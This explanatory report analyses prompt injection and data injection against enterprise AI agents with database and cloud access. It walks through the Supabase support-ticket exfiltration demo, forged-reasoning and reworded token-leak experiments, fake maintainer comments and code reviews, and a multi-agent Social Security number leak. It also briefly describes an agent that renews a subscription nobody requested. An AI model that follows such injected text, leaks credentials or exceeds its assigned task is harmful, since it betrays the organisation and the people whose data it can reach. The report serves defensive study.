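# Data Theft and Malware Execution Through Enterprise AI Agents with Database and Cloud Access

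## What are these agents connected to, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a database query or a shell command, in a loop to carry out a task. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reached nearly the same definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after collecting 211 definitions from other people. The model outputs a tool call, the software around it (the harness) runs the call and returns the result, and the model then makes another call or stops.

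Companies connect these agents to sales databases, customer records, source code and cloud accounts, because an agent without access to any of these can do little useful work. But an outsider who can place text where the agent will read it may get the agent to use the company's permissions to copy data out or run malicious code. The best-documented cases involve four kinds of product, which differ in what the agent can do and whose permissions it uses.

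Snowflake sells a cloud database that companies use to analyse business data. Its coding agent, CoCo (formerly Cortex Code), has a version that runs in a terminal on the user's computer. There it edits files and runs shell commands and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It accesses the company's data as the user, with the same permissions.

Supabase hosts databases for application developers, many of whom write code with an AI assistant such as the editor Cursor. They can connect the assistant to their database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. Supabase's MCP server, the program that provides the tools, can list tables, execute SQL, read logs and deploy small programs. Because the server acts with the developer's permissions, Supabase advises developers not to connect it to production data or give it to their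 customers.

Salesforce stores customer records, and its Agentforce agents work inside that system to summarise accounts before meetings, draft sales emails or answer customers' questions. Each agent has a "running user", which Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* defines as the identity that determines what the agent can access and do. An agent for employees is logged in as the person it is helping. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* explains that a manager and a more junior colleague can therefore ask the same agent the same question and see different records.

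Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and its AgentCore service hosts agents that customers have built. Each agent runs under a role, which is an identity with attached permissions that a program uses to act in a cloud account or database. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* calls the agent's role the execution role, and the customer chooses what it permits. Google Cloud also hosts agents, but its term "service agent" refers to an identity that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's resources, not to an AI agent.

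### One request, from question to answer

Snowflake's *CoCo CLI* includes the sample request "Write a query for top 10 customers by revenue". Suppose an analyst types this and asks to see the result.

The harness sends the sentence to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names the SQL tool and contains a query. The model has not accessed the database yet, because it can only produce text, and the harness determines what happens to that text.

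Many products add a human approval step here, so a person must accept an agent's action before it runs. By default, CoCo skips that step for queries that only read data and prompts the user before a query that changes data or switches to another role, according to Snowflake's *Security best practices for CoCo CLI*. Similarly, it runs shell commands that list or print files without asking, but prompts the user before commands that delete or download things. Other products use an allowlist of permitted commands or destinations, and the harness blocks everything else or asks for approval.

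The analyst's query only reads data, so the harness runs it. The harness needs a credential to prove to the database who is asking, so it looks up a stored connection in a settings file in the analyst's home directory. The analyst may have signed in through a browser or may use an access token, a string of characters that works much like a password. The connection also specifies a role, and Snowflake checks every query against that role's permissions. Snowflake returns ten rows. The harness adds them as text to the model's earlier input, and the model writes the answer.

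The database confirmed that the role may read the revenue table, but no step in this sequence compared the query with the analyst's question to check that the analyst wanted the table read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) bases its advice on this distinction, noting that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent might do there. The distinction hardly matters when an analyst writes SQL by hand, because the same person decides what to ask and writes the query. It matters more with an agent, because the model writing the query has also read other material that may influence what it writes.

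The ten rows from the sales table may include customer names entered through a web form that anybody can fill in. If someone had typed instructions into the name field, the model would have received them in the same stream of text as the analyst's question.

### An attacker who can only write

We assume the attacker has no account at the company, no stolen password and no program on its network, but can write text that the agent may later read as part of its work, whether in a support ticket, an email, a web page, a sales enquiry or a file in a public code repository. Placing instructions for the agent in such text is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writing as David C, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software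 to approve the application.

Indirect injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules. In indirect injection the user is the victim, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out, and one poisoned document can affect everyone whose agent retrieves it. The paper treats jailbreaking as a second stage that an attacker may need after getting instructions in front of the model, but can skip if the model would follow the instructions anyway. This exception covers much enterprise work, because tasks such as reading a table and posting a reply to a ticket are ordinary for a database agent and break no safety rule.

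Attackers face obstacles. An outsider usually cannot see the agent's settings or know when it will read the text, and a model does not respond identically every time. Models have also become harder to mislead. In August 2026, Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reported on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covering 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any such mode could catch a software package whose setup instructions look routine but whose download steals data. The result also covers only one vendor's models in one configuration, while companies run many others.

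Security engineers named this sort of attack the "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

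A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, and had no way to keep them apart. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. An agent that summarises support tickets can become unsafe in the same way when a developer connects it to the whole database.

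Hardy's remedy does not carry over to language models. He made the compiler present a specific permission for each file it wrote, so that a user's request could never draw on the compiler's own authority. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no built-in separation between instructions and data on which to base such a fix, and concludes that designers have to limit what a misled model can do. The problem is also worse for agents because the Tymshare user had the right to run the compiler, whereas someone who submits a support ticket has no right to run anything.

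### Data leaving and code running

An attacker may want the agent to send data out or run a program. Exfiltration is moving data to someone who is not entitled to it. The data leaves through an outbound channel, which is any route by which an agent's actions or output can reach someone outside the organisation. An email tool is an outbound channel, and so is a reply on a support ticket that the attacker can read. An image in the agent's answer is also one if the image's web address contains the stolen text and the user's browser loads it.

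In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions for data theft: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate externally. Willison argues that when all three are present, an attacker can easily trick the agent into handing the data over. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The test is useful because an administrator can apply it without knowing anything about the model. People can easily create all three conditions by accident, since MCP encourages them to combine tools from different sources, each harmless alone. Sometimes a single server meets all three conditions, as Willison observed of the Supabase case in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

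An attack that runs hostile code does not need all three parts of the trifecta. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that the trifecta covers only exfiltration and welcomed a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Changing state includes deleting a file or installing a program. Willison soon objected, in a Hacker News post as simonw (2025, *New prompt injection papers*), that the rule's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, even though that combination can do harm without access to private data.

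To run code through an agent, an attacker needs only two things: the agent must read text an outsider could have written, and it must have a tool that runs commands or code which no approval step or allowlist reliably stops. A coding agent meets both conditions. The attack can work without private data or an outbound channel, but access to either can increase the damage. How much damage it does depends largely on the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit which files, networks and accounts a program can reach.

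Code execution can also lead to data theft through stored credentials. Snowflake warns that scripts CoCo runs on the user's machine are not confined, although users can configure a sandbox for commands. A hostile script started this way runs under the analyst's account and can read the connection settings, saved conversations and any access token in the environment variables (values the operating system passes to running programs). Snowflake recommends file permissions that block the computer's other users, but these do not stop a script running under the analyst's own account. With a working token, the script can query the database directly, so the model cannot refuse the query and CoCo's approval prompts never appear.

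On a cloud platform, the credentials often come from a metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine where programs running on that machine can get temporary credentials. AgentCore includes a code interpreter, a service that runs code written by a model, usually inside a sandbox. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes it as an isolated, containerised environment. Customers can also configure their own version, choosing its network setting and a role that, according to AWS, defines which AWS resources the interpreter can access. If hostile code obtains that role's credentials, it can read whatever the role can read. Security engineers therefore emphasise least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs.

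### What a report of an "AI agent attack" may mean

News coverage of these risks mixes events that support quite different conclusions. The Supabase case was a research demonstration, in which researchers attack a system that they set up themselves or have permission to test. The security firm General Analysis built it around a fictional developer and ticket, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* states that no customer has reported a data leak through MCP. A demonstration shows that an attack can work in the configuration tested, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. The lack of reported leaks is weak evidence that none occurred, since theft through a legitimate role can look like ordinary queries in the logs.

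A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that its maker can fix, such as the one that let a text file start malware through Snowflake's coding agent. Demonstrations often uncover vulnerabilities, and Willison found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the dozens on record by mid-2025, usually by closing the outbound channel. Vendors do not always agree that a reported behaviour is a vulnerability. One researcher showed that Google's coding tool Antigravity could leak data through images, and said Google had classed the behaviour as intended.

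An attack has victims only if somebody used the technique against an organisation that had not agreed to it, and took data or ran code. Published totals seldom separate out these attacks. Brodt and colleagues analyse 36 "prominent studies and real-world incidents" together, so their total is not a count of companies harmed.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database. In a milder, hypothetical example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. A filter for hidden instructions would not catch this, because there are none. Requiring a person to approve every new commitment would stop the payment, whether the agent had made a mistake or an outsider had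 misled it.

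## Why do agents follow instructions hidden in the data they read?

The model receives the ten rows from the analyst's query in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), along with its standing instructions and the analyst's question. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that developers try to separate these parts by marking each stretch of text with a message role, such as the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. These message roles are unrelated to the roles that grant permissions in a cloud account, but they are also meant to carry different amounts of authority. Developers train models to obey the user within the limits of the system prompt, and to treat tool output as information rather than as instructions.

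But the markers are also tokens, and no separate program enforces them. The model learned in training how much weight to give marked text, and this statistical tendency can fail on unfamiliar wording.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL injection, where a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a quotation mark in the right place, the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command and runs it.

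Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection when developers use them consistently. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure before it fills the placeholder, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value. New attack wordings don't defeat this defence because it doesn't have to recognise malicious input.

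A harness can put a customer's name inside tool-output markers, but the model still processes the name and the user's request in the same way, and either can affect what it writes next. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers moved an instruction from one message role to another and often got the same output.

### Role confusion

Those studies left two explanations open. A model might recognize that an instruction came from a tool and follow it anyway, or it might fail to recognize the source. To find out which, Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in the markers for five message roles, then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to predict the marker from the activations. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe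 could learn only the effect of the markers.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. When the researchers removed every marker, the figure was 83%. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, it was 85%, and the probe gave the user role only 2%. The result depended on the style of the passage and hardly at all on the markers.

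In a larger test that more closely resembled a real injection, Ye and colleagues used four models and 200 real conversations, placing text written by users inside tool-output markers. The probe still gave the text a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. They call this role confusion, in which a model treats text that sounds like the user as having the user's authority, wherever it came from.

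The same paper includes a test of file theft in which an agent with shell access had to summarise a web page while a file of secrets was stored on its machine. The page contained a fake user command to upload that file. In 100 attacks, the plain command worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. The researchers then added forged reasoning that imitated the model's style and justified the upload, and success rates rose to 56–70% on all the models.

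The quality of the forged argument hardly mattered. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the model's characteristic phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that the model was not judging the argument on its merits.

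Most injections contain no forged reasoning, so Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary commands. They wrote 212 framings for one fixed exfiltration command, some of which stated that the text came from the user, and made 1,000 attempts. The command succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the probe found the least resemblance to user text and in 70% of those where it found the most. The probe measured this resemblance before the model began its response. The framings may also have influenced the models in other ways, and the probes covered only four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may separate the message roles better. Still, the results explain why adding clearer markers has not stopped these attacks.

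### The same leak in different words

A model can refuse an injected command because it correctly identifies where the command came from, or because the command resembles attacks it was trained on. A benchmark of familiar attacks can't distinguish these two cases, but in the second, an attack with new wording should succeed.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much wording matters. Their agent held a fake access token and had instructions to send it only to one trusted address. It had to summarise an attacker-controlled web page and could take a single action, which the test software recorded without sending anything. Each trial paired a clean page with a poisoned one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the token after reading the clean page and leaked it after the poisoned one.

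The first set contained ten kinds of fairly obvious attack, including direct orders, text hidden in a page's code and a fake IT audit. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, leaked nothing in 200 trials. The smaller GPT-4o-mini leaked in 10% of trials, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 19.5%. These results alone would suggest that more capable models are safe.

Rahman and Kim then reworded the request for the same leak. One page presented the token as an integrity signature that the outgoing message needed, and another presented it as an ordinary configuration value. GPT-4o leaked the token in every trial with either page. Another page, which gave the attacker's address a name similar to the trusted one, succeeded 70% of the time. In one of those runs, GPT-4o's message called the attacker's address the "trusted collector". Rewording raised the leak rate well above its starting point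 on five of the six models, all except Mistral 7B, which had already leaked in 26% of trials with the obvious attacks.

The models were vulnerable to different wordings. The configuration version worked every time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o-mini, while a version that presented the token as a required login field never worked on GPT-4o but worked 85% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can't rely on any one wording, but can easily try several. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the signature version, whose success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 0 to 100%, with an average of 52%. They calculated that an attacker who tried three of the five would succeed at least once about 96% of the time.

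That 96% applies to variations on a pretext already known to work. Rahman and Kim also wrote 13 new pretexts from scratch, and none worked in 130 trials. When they put some of the failed ideas into the page that had worked, the success rate rose to as much as 60%. Anyone who obtains a working page can adapt it, even if inventing a new attack takes skill.

The experiment also suggests that these pages did not succeed by getting the model to override a rule. When the researchers deleted the confidentiality instruction, the obvious attacks still failed every time, and the success rate of the reworded attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o apparently ignored the obvious attacks for other reasons and treated the reworded ones as part of its task.

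### False data in place of commands

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any command. Suppose a finance employee asks an agent to pay the invoices that the head of purchasing has approved. An outsider sends an email containing text formatted to look like a second email, in which the head of purchasing approves the outsider's invoice. If the agent mistakes this text for a real email, it pays the outsider while following the employee's instruction.

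*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, in which the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data, rather than for an instruction as in the attacks discussed so far. The paper classes data an agent reads as trusted if the tool itself generates it (a sender's address, the author of a comment, the record of which tools have run) and as untrusted if outsiders can write it, such as the body of an email.

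The method resembles SQL injection because the attacker imitates the punctuation that separates one field from the next. A database parser follows exact syntax, so a program can neutralise a quotation mark by putting a backslash before it. A language model interprets punctuation by likelihood, and Choi and colleagues found that models often treated even neutralised quotation marks as real boundaries. Careful formatting by the tool therefore does not give a model the same protection it gives a database.

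The researchers tested six models on the technique alone. It succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of attempts on data in JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3–100% on web page data. They also attacked commercial products. In one demonstration, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix a project's maintainer recommended in a public discussion. The attacker posts a comment containing a fake second comment, made to look like the maintainer's, that recommends a command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. Each asked the developer for permission before running the command, but the explanation it displayed relied on the forged comment.

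In another demonstration, the attacker proposed a malicious code change and wrote a description that imitated the record of a completed code review. The same three agents treated the review as complete and moved to merge the change without reading the code.

To carry out these attacks, an attacker must know the format in which the agent receives its data. Choi and colleagues argue that attackers can learn it, since much of the software is open source and the researchers extracted some formats from the models themselves. Unpredictable formats can help defenders. A related attack, which tricks a web agent into clicking the wrong button, failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser because Atlas labels page elements with random identifiers that an outsider can't guess.

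### Training, warnings and filters

Developers can train a model to resist injection, add a warning to the system prompt, or filter text before the model reads it. Each defense makes some attacks less likely to succeed, but the experiments show where each one fails.

SecAlign is a training method that teaches a model to ignore instructions in a designated data channel. Rahman and Kim tested it on a textbook injection that told the model to print a fixed phrase. The untrained model complied in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. When they used the SecAlign model as a tool-calling agent and attacked it with the reworded pages, it leaked the token 32.5% of the time. An agent without the training leaked it 21.2% of the time, but identical set-ups differed by about 13 percentage points between runs, so the comparison doesn't show that SecAlign increased leakage. SecAlign's developers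 also designed it for text instructions, not tool use.

Ye and colleagues expect this pattern to recur as long as models recognise attacks by their wording. They concede that training models to do this works up to a point, and that the leading models catch most older attacks. But one of their worries is that a model taught to distrust anything resembling an upload request will also distrust the user's real ones. In effect, the model decides what to allow, and the user loses some control over it.

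How well a warning works depends heavily on its wording. Rahman and Kim found that telling the agent not to disclose the token barely helped. A longer instruction, which listed signing, encoding, logging and similar acts and forbade sending the token "in any form", stopped all 120 reworded attacks. When they kept a list of specific acts but dropped "in any form", 39 of 80 attacks succeeded. A company could reasonably include the broad version, since it is easy to add, but it would be unwise to rely on a protection that one edit to the prompt can undo.

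Filters did better in the same study. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini only to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones, although the same model, working as the agent, had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials. Judging a page seems to be easier than resisting its instructions during another task. The filter's prompt described the kind of attack to look for, so the researchers treat the 100% detection rate as an upper limit. They also note that other work has defeated such detectors by disguising the injection from them too.

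Commercial products may combine several of these layers. When Rahman and Kim tested the ChatGPT product with four kinds of page, it leaked nothing in 48 trials. GPT-4o had leaked the token every time on some of the same pretexts when they called it directly. They could not tell whether a filter, a stricter system prompt or a different model was responsible for the difference. A company that builds its own agent on the same supplier's model may not get the same protection.

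These defences do little against false data. A filter that looks for commands won't catch a forged sender field, because the field contains no command. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request won't catch it either, because the agent is still doing the requested task. When Choi and colleagues tested both types of attack against current agent defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while injected data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Removing the imitated punctuation from incoming data prevents the data attack, but it made the agents much less useful. Designs that separate the component that reads outside text from the component that acts can stop injected commands, but Choi and colleagues judge that they don't prevent data injection.

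### Success rates in recent system cards

The experiments on GPT-4o are more useful for explaining how injection works than for predicting how often it succeeds today. The main source for current success rates is the system card, a document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a new model. Developers count successes differently, so the number of attempts matters as much as the percentage.

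According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, whose card Anthropic published in July 2026, succeeded 2.0% of the time on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8, whose card appeared two months earlier, was 5.5%. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 5 and improved its models' resistance to injection. In early September, it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but noted one respect in which the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that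 the card for those two models, Anthropic's newest, has its own section on injection.

OpenAI updated its card for the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results for attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. When GPT-Red attacked as the user, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. For instructions hidden in emails, files, web pages or tool results, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These are rates per attempt, whereas the 2.0% for Opus 5 covers 15 attempts. They also describe an earlier generation, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September.

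In its model card for Gemini 3, since superseded, Google reported that resistance to prompt injection had improved but gave no absolute attack success rate, as VentureBeat pointed out in a comparison of developers' disclosures. In a later comparison, VentureBeat found that the developers also used different tests. Anthropic reported results from outside benchmarks and an internal browser test, while OpenAI reported results from an internal test of connected services. These disclosures therefore can't be used to rank the three companies' models.

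A public contest gives a less favourable picture than most cards, though it tested older models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, AI companies and the British and American government testing institutes, invited people to hijack agents through the data the agents read, without the user noticing. Their paper, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. Human attackers can change tactics after each failed attempt, which a fixed benchmark doesn't capture.

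The large fall from 5.5% to 2.0% in two months suggests that training against attacks can achieve more than Ye and colleagues' account might imply. But some attacks still succeed, whereas a parameterised query completely blocks SQL injection through its parameters. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

### From one poisoned record to a hundred

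A low rate per attempt matters less if the attacker can make many attempts. Suppose each poisoned record has probability *p* of misleading the agent, and the agent reads *n* of them. If the outcomes are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each record has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p* = 1%) and an attacker submits 100 of them (*n* = 100), the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Submitting 100 support tickets or web forms takes an attacker very little effort.

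By the same formula, a 3.77% chance of success per attempt would become about 44% over 15 independent attempts, which is why per-attempt and 15-attempt rates differ so much. None of the 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test of Claude's auto mode succeeded, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker would have a one-in-three chance of at least one success over 100 records.

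Older figures, however, cast doubt on the assumption that attempts are independent. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that controls a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success would have passed 79% by the eighth. In the test, it was 78.6% after 200 attempts without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The agent evidently failed early in some scenarios and resisted almost every attempt in others.

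Wording can produce the same effect. If one text in a hundred always works on a given model and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one text at random and submits it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because every copy gets the same result. Submitting 100 different texts could make success almost certain. Some of Rahman and Kim's paraphrases always worked and others never did, which suggests that real attacks lie somewhere between these extremes.

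An injected instruction also works only if the agent reads the record containing it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed injections at different points in 20 simulated office tasks. GPT-4o-mini followed 60% of those in the first tool result, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. The rate fell mostly because the agent often finished before reaching the injection, as it did in 13 of the 20 trials at each of the later two positions. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none, partly because it often answered without calling the tools. An agent that reads only the five newest tickets gives an attacker at most five chances per run, however many are waiting.

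Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An attacker who sees the agent's replies, as a customer does on a support ticket, can learn from each failure and change the next text, so the probability of success may rise with each attempt. The 63% therefore illustrates how risk grows over many attempts, but it is not a forecast. To make a forecast, a company would have to test its own agent with varied texts in the places where outsiders can write.

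## How can one database record expose the rest of the database?

Outsiders can write to a company's database through support tickets. In its 2025 demonstration on Supabase, General Analysis posted a single message in a support ticket. When a developer asked an AI assistant only for a list of recent tickets, the assistant copied a table of secret keys to a place where the message's sender could read it.

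### From a support ticket to the company's keys

The set-up imitated a company with a customer support site. According to Tansive, which makes open-source software for running agents, the database had separate tables for tickets, the messages in each ticket, and integration tokens, the secret keys that let the company's software log in to other services. Customers could read and write messages in their own tickets. Row-level security, database rules that limit which rows each user may read or change, blocked their access to the token table.

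The attacker posed as a customer and posted a message telling the assistant to read the token table and add its contents to the same ticket. The database stored this message like any other. Nothing more happened until a developer opened the Cursor editor and asked its assistant for the latest tickets.

The model called Supabase's MCP server, which queried the database under a role named service_role. Supabase intends this role for trusted programs, and row-level security does not apply to it. The results included the attacker's message, and the model followed the instructions in it. It queried the token table, and the database returned the rows because service_role may read them. Willison recounts that the model then inserted a new message containing the tokens into the attacker's ticket. The attacker only had to open the ticket to read them.

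The database applied its rules correctly at every step. The service role had permission to read the tokens and to post in the ticket, and the customer had permission to read the ticket. But no rule prevented the agent from copying a row from a table customers can't see into one they can.

General Analysis gave its attacker some inside knowledge that a real outsider might have to guess. The attacker knew that the support staff used Cursor with the Supabase server, and its message included the token table's exact name. However, Supabase's server can list the tables, so an agent might find the right one from a description.

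### When a leak is possible

The attack worked because the agent could read something the attacker had written and could write something the attacker could read. Let *W* be the places where the attacker can write and *R* the places the attacker can read. Let *A* be the places the agent can read and *B* the places where it can write. An injected record can cause a leak only if

*A* ∩ *W* ≠ ∅ and *B* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅,

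which means that *A* overlaps with *W*, and *B* with *R*. Without the first overlap, the instructions never reach the model. Without the second, the data never reaches the attacker. If both exist, the data at risk is everything in *A* that is not in *R*, or in other words, everything that the agent can read and the attacker can't.

In the demonstration, the message table belonged to all four sets, so it alone provided both overlaps. The token table was in *A* but not in *R*, so the attacker had something to gain by involving the agent.

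A leak is possible when this condition is met, and its likelihood depends on the model and the wording. The condition covers the same three elements as Willison's lethal trifecta but also shows how much the company could lose.

Narrower permissions reduce the loss but don't necessarily prevent a leak. If the developer had connected the assistant under a role that could read and write only the two support tables, the tokens would have been safe. But both overlaps would remain, and an attacker could still obtain other customers' messages, which may contain addresses, account details and passwords that people pasted in while asking for help.

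The set *B* includes the database tables and every outbound channel. Attacks on Salesforce's Agentforce have used such channels. If one agent passes its results to another, the sets must cover the whole chain, because text that the first agent reads can affect what the second one sends.

### What Supabase disputed and what it changed

In its September 2025 reply, Supabase accepted that connecting an agent to a live production database without further safeguards could leak data, but it denied that MCP "bypasses" row-level security. It said the rules had stayed in force and the server had operated with higher privileges. General Analysis had described the same role as bypassing the rules, so the two accounts differ mainly in wording. The distinction still affects the fix, because the developer needed to connect the agent under a different role, not patch a bug in row-level security.

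Supabase had already tried to make the model less likely to obey injected text. It wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, tested the warning on weaker models that are easier to mislead, and experimented with a classifier to detect dangerous content. Supabase said these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Read-only mode instead limits what a misled agent can do. According to Supabase's documentation, the server then runs SQL as a database user that cannot write, and it disables tools that make changes, such as creating projects or deploying programs. In this mode, the agent in General Analysis's set-up could not have posted the tokens in the ticket. Supabase recommends read-only mode, but the developer has to turn it on.

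Read-only mode removes database writes from *B* but leaves *A* unchanged. A misled agent could still query the token table and display the tokens in the developer's editor. The attacker can't see the editor, so the tokens stay inside the company unless the session has another outbound channel. Developers often add one without thinking about the database, for example by connecting the same assistant to a public code repository.

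Other settings would have helped less. One restricts the agent to a single Supabase project, but the tickets and the tokens were in the same project. Another lets the developer switch off groups of tools, but the assistant needed the database tools to list the tickets.

Supabase also recommends that developers manually approve every tool call. An attentive developer who had asked for tickets might well have rejected a query for tokens. But Supabase warns that people tire of approving calls, and that part of a call may be off the screen when they approve it.

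In its reply, Supabase mainly advises keeping agents away from production data, but acknowledges that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database and develop directly on the one their customers use. They also tend to have no security team, so the people who most need this advice are the least likely to hear it. Supabase therefore announced plans for a "production mode" that would lock down risky functions, access tokens with narrower permissions, and an MCP server that would apply a project's existing permissions and row-level security. The MCP server change would directly address the role used in the demonstration.

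### Is the role the whole problem?

A database administrator might object that the demonstration only shows what happens when a developer gives the agent the wrong role. If the agent had no more access than its user, ordinary access control would protect the rest of the database.

Earlier research on prompt-to-SQL injection, which an attacker could use to misuse chatbots that answer questions from a database, gives this objection some support. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) explains how the attack works in a chatbot built with LangChain, a software library for language model applications. LangChain puts the visitor's question into a template, the model completes the template with an SQL query, and LangChain runs the query. In the paper's example, the chatbot's account can access all tables and run any type of SQL statement, so a visitor with no database account can get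 at the data by asking in plain language. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because the model writes the whole command.

Pedro and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could also plant the instructions in stored data, as General Analysis later did. But *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these experiments involved a single agent with no access controls, and that such controls would have prevented many of the attacks.

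Access control prevents the direct attack. If the chatbot runs each query with the visitor's permissions, visitors can obtain only what they were already allowed to see. With planted instructions, however, the attacker is not the user, and the query runs with the permissions of the user, who may have access to a lot of data.

### A leak through a privileged user

Naik and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and Toyota Motor Europe, built a system with access control to test this case. An orchestrator agent splits up a request and delegates the parts to two specialised agents. The SQL agent turns questions into database queries, and the notification agent sends emails.

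The database holds employee records in two tables. Any user may query the public table, which lists employees' departments. The private table contains their Social Security numbers, and the SQL agent can query it only when the user has the necessary privilege. For all other users, the agent cannot find out that the table exists. An attacker without the privilege therefore cannot get the Social Security numbers by asking the system directly, however persuasive the wording.

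The attacker puts instructions in a text field of the public table. Later, a privileged employee asks something harmless, such as which department a colleague called Mark works in. The SQL agent reads the attacker's text while looking up the answer. If the agent follows the instructions, it queries the private table, which the database allows because the employee has access to it. The agent then returns the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to send them to an outside address. If the orchestrator complies, it passes the request to the notification agent, which sends the email.

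Access control limited the set *A* to what the current user could read. This protected the private table from unprivileged users, but *A* included the table whenever a privileged employee asked a question.

The researchers inserted the text themselves and did not show how a real attacker would insert it. They suggest that the attacker could be a junior employee with permission to add public records, or a customer whose complaint the company automatically files in a database. The second possibility closely resembles the Supabase demonstration. In the researchers' experiment, though, the text was in the department name field, which few outsiders could edit.

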